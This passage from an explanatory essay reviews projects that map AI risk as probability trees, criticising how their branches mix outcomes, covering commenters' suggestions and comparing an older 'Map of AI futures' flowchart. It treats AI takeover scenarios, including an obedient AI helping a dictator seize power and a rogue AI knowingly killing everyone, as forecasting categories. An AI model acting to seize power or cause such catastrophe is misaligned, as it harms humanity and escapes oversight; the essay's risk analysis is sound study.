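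The branches don't separate the outcomes either. They sort worlds by how many AI systems create the danger and what those systems know. An obedient AI that knowingly helps a dictator seize permanent power belongs in the same final branch as a rogue AI that knowingly kills everyone. That branch would mix Christiano's 22% for takeover with his 15% for other damage. The team's second post, also called *We made a map of the doom debate*, assumes that the danger is existential and says the scenarios shouldn't change too much for a different danger. That seems doubtful for a peaceful takeover, which could happen through trade without any AI system expecting a catastrophe.

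Commenters wanted the tree to include other factors, such as the speed of AI progress, the difficulty of alignment and the chance that governments agree on a strong ban. Two thought it didn't matter whether the AI knows that it might cause a catastrophe. Someone from the project replied that "AI" also covers simple systems, such as software that detects missiles, and accepted that some branches would be meaningless to some users and essential to others. The site's ready-made trees for famous people also call for caution, since an AI system generated them from public statements and the people haven't endorsed them.

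*Are we locked into p(doom)?*, by a participant in the project, criticises an earlier version for concentrating on the AI agent. That version's branch for the external environment had only two entries, human policy that favours AI development and a continuing capacity to develop it, and both were arguably already certain. The participant thought the usual argument for AI doom has the same gap, because it treats the world where the harm happens as passive. The gap matters for the non-takeover parts of a breakdown, such as Christiano's 9% and 15%, which depend heavily on how governments, armies and economies respond to rapid change.

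An older personal project, *Map of AI futures*, comes closer to a breakdown by outcome. Users set conditional probabilities in a flowchart, and the site calculates separate totals for good, ambiguous and existentially bad futures. The commenter's immortal dictator would fit the ambiguous category, but the existentially bad category still combines extinction with takeovers that people survive.
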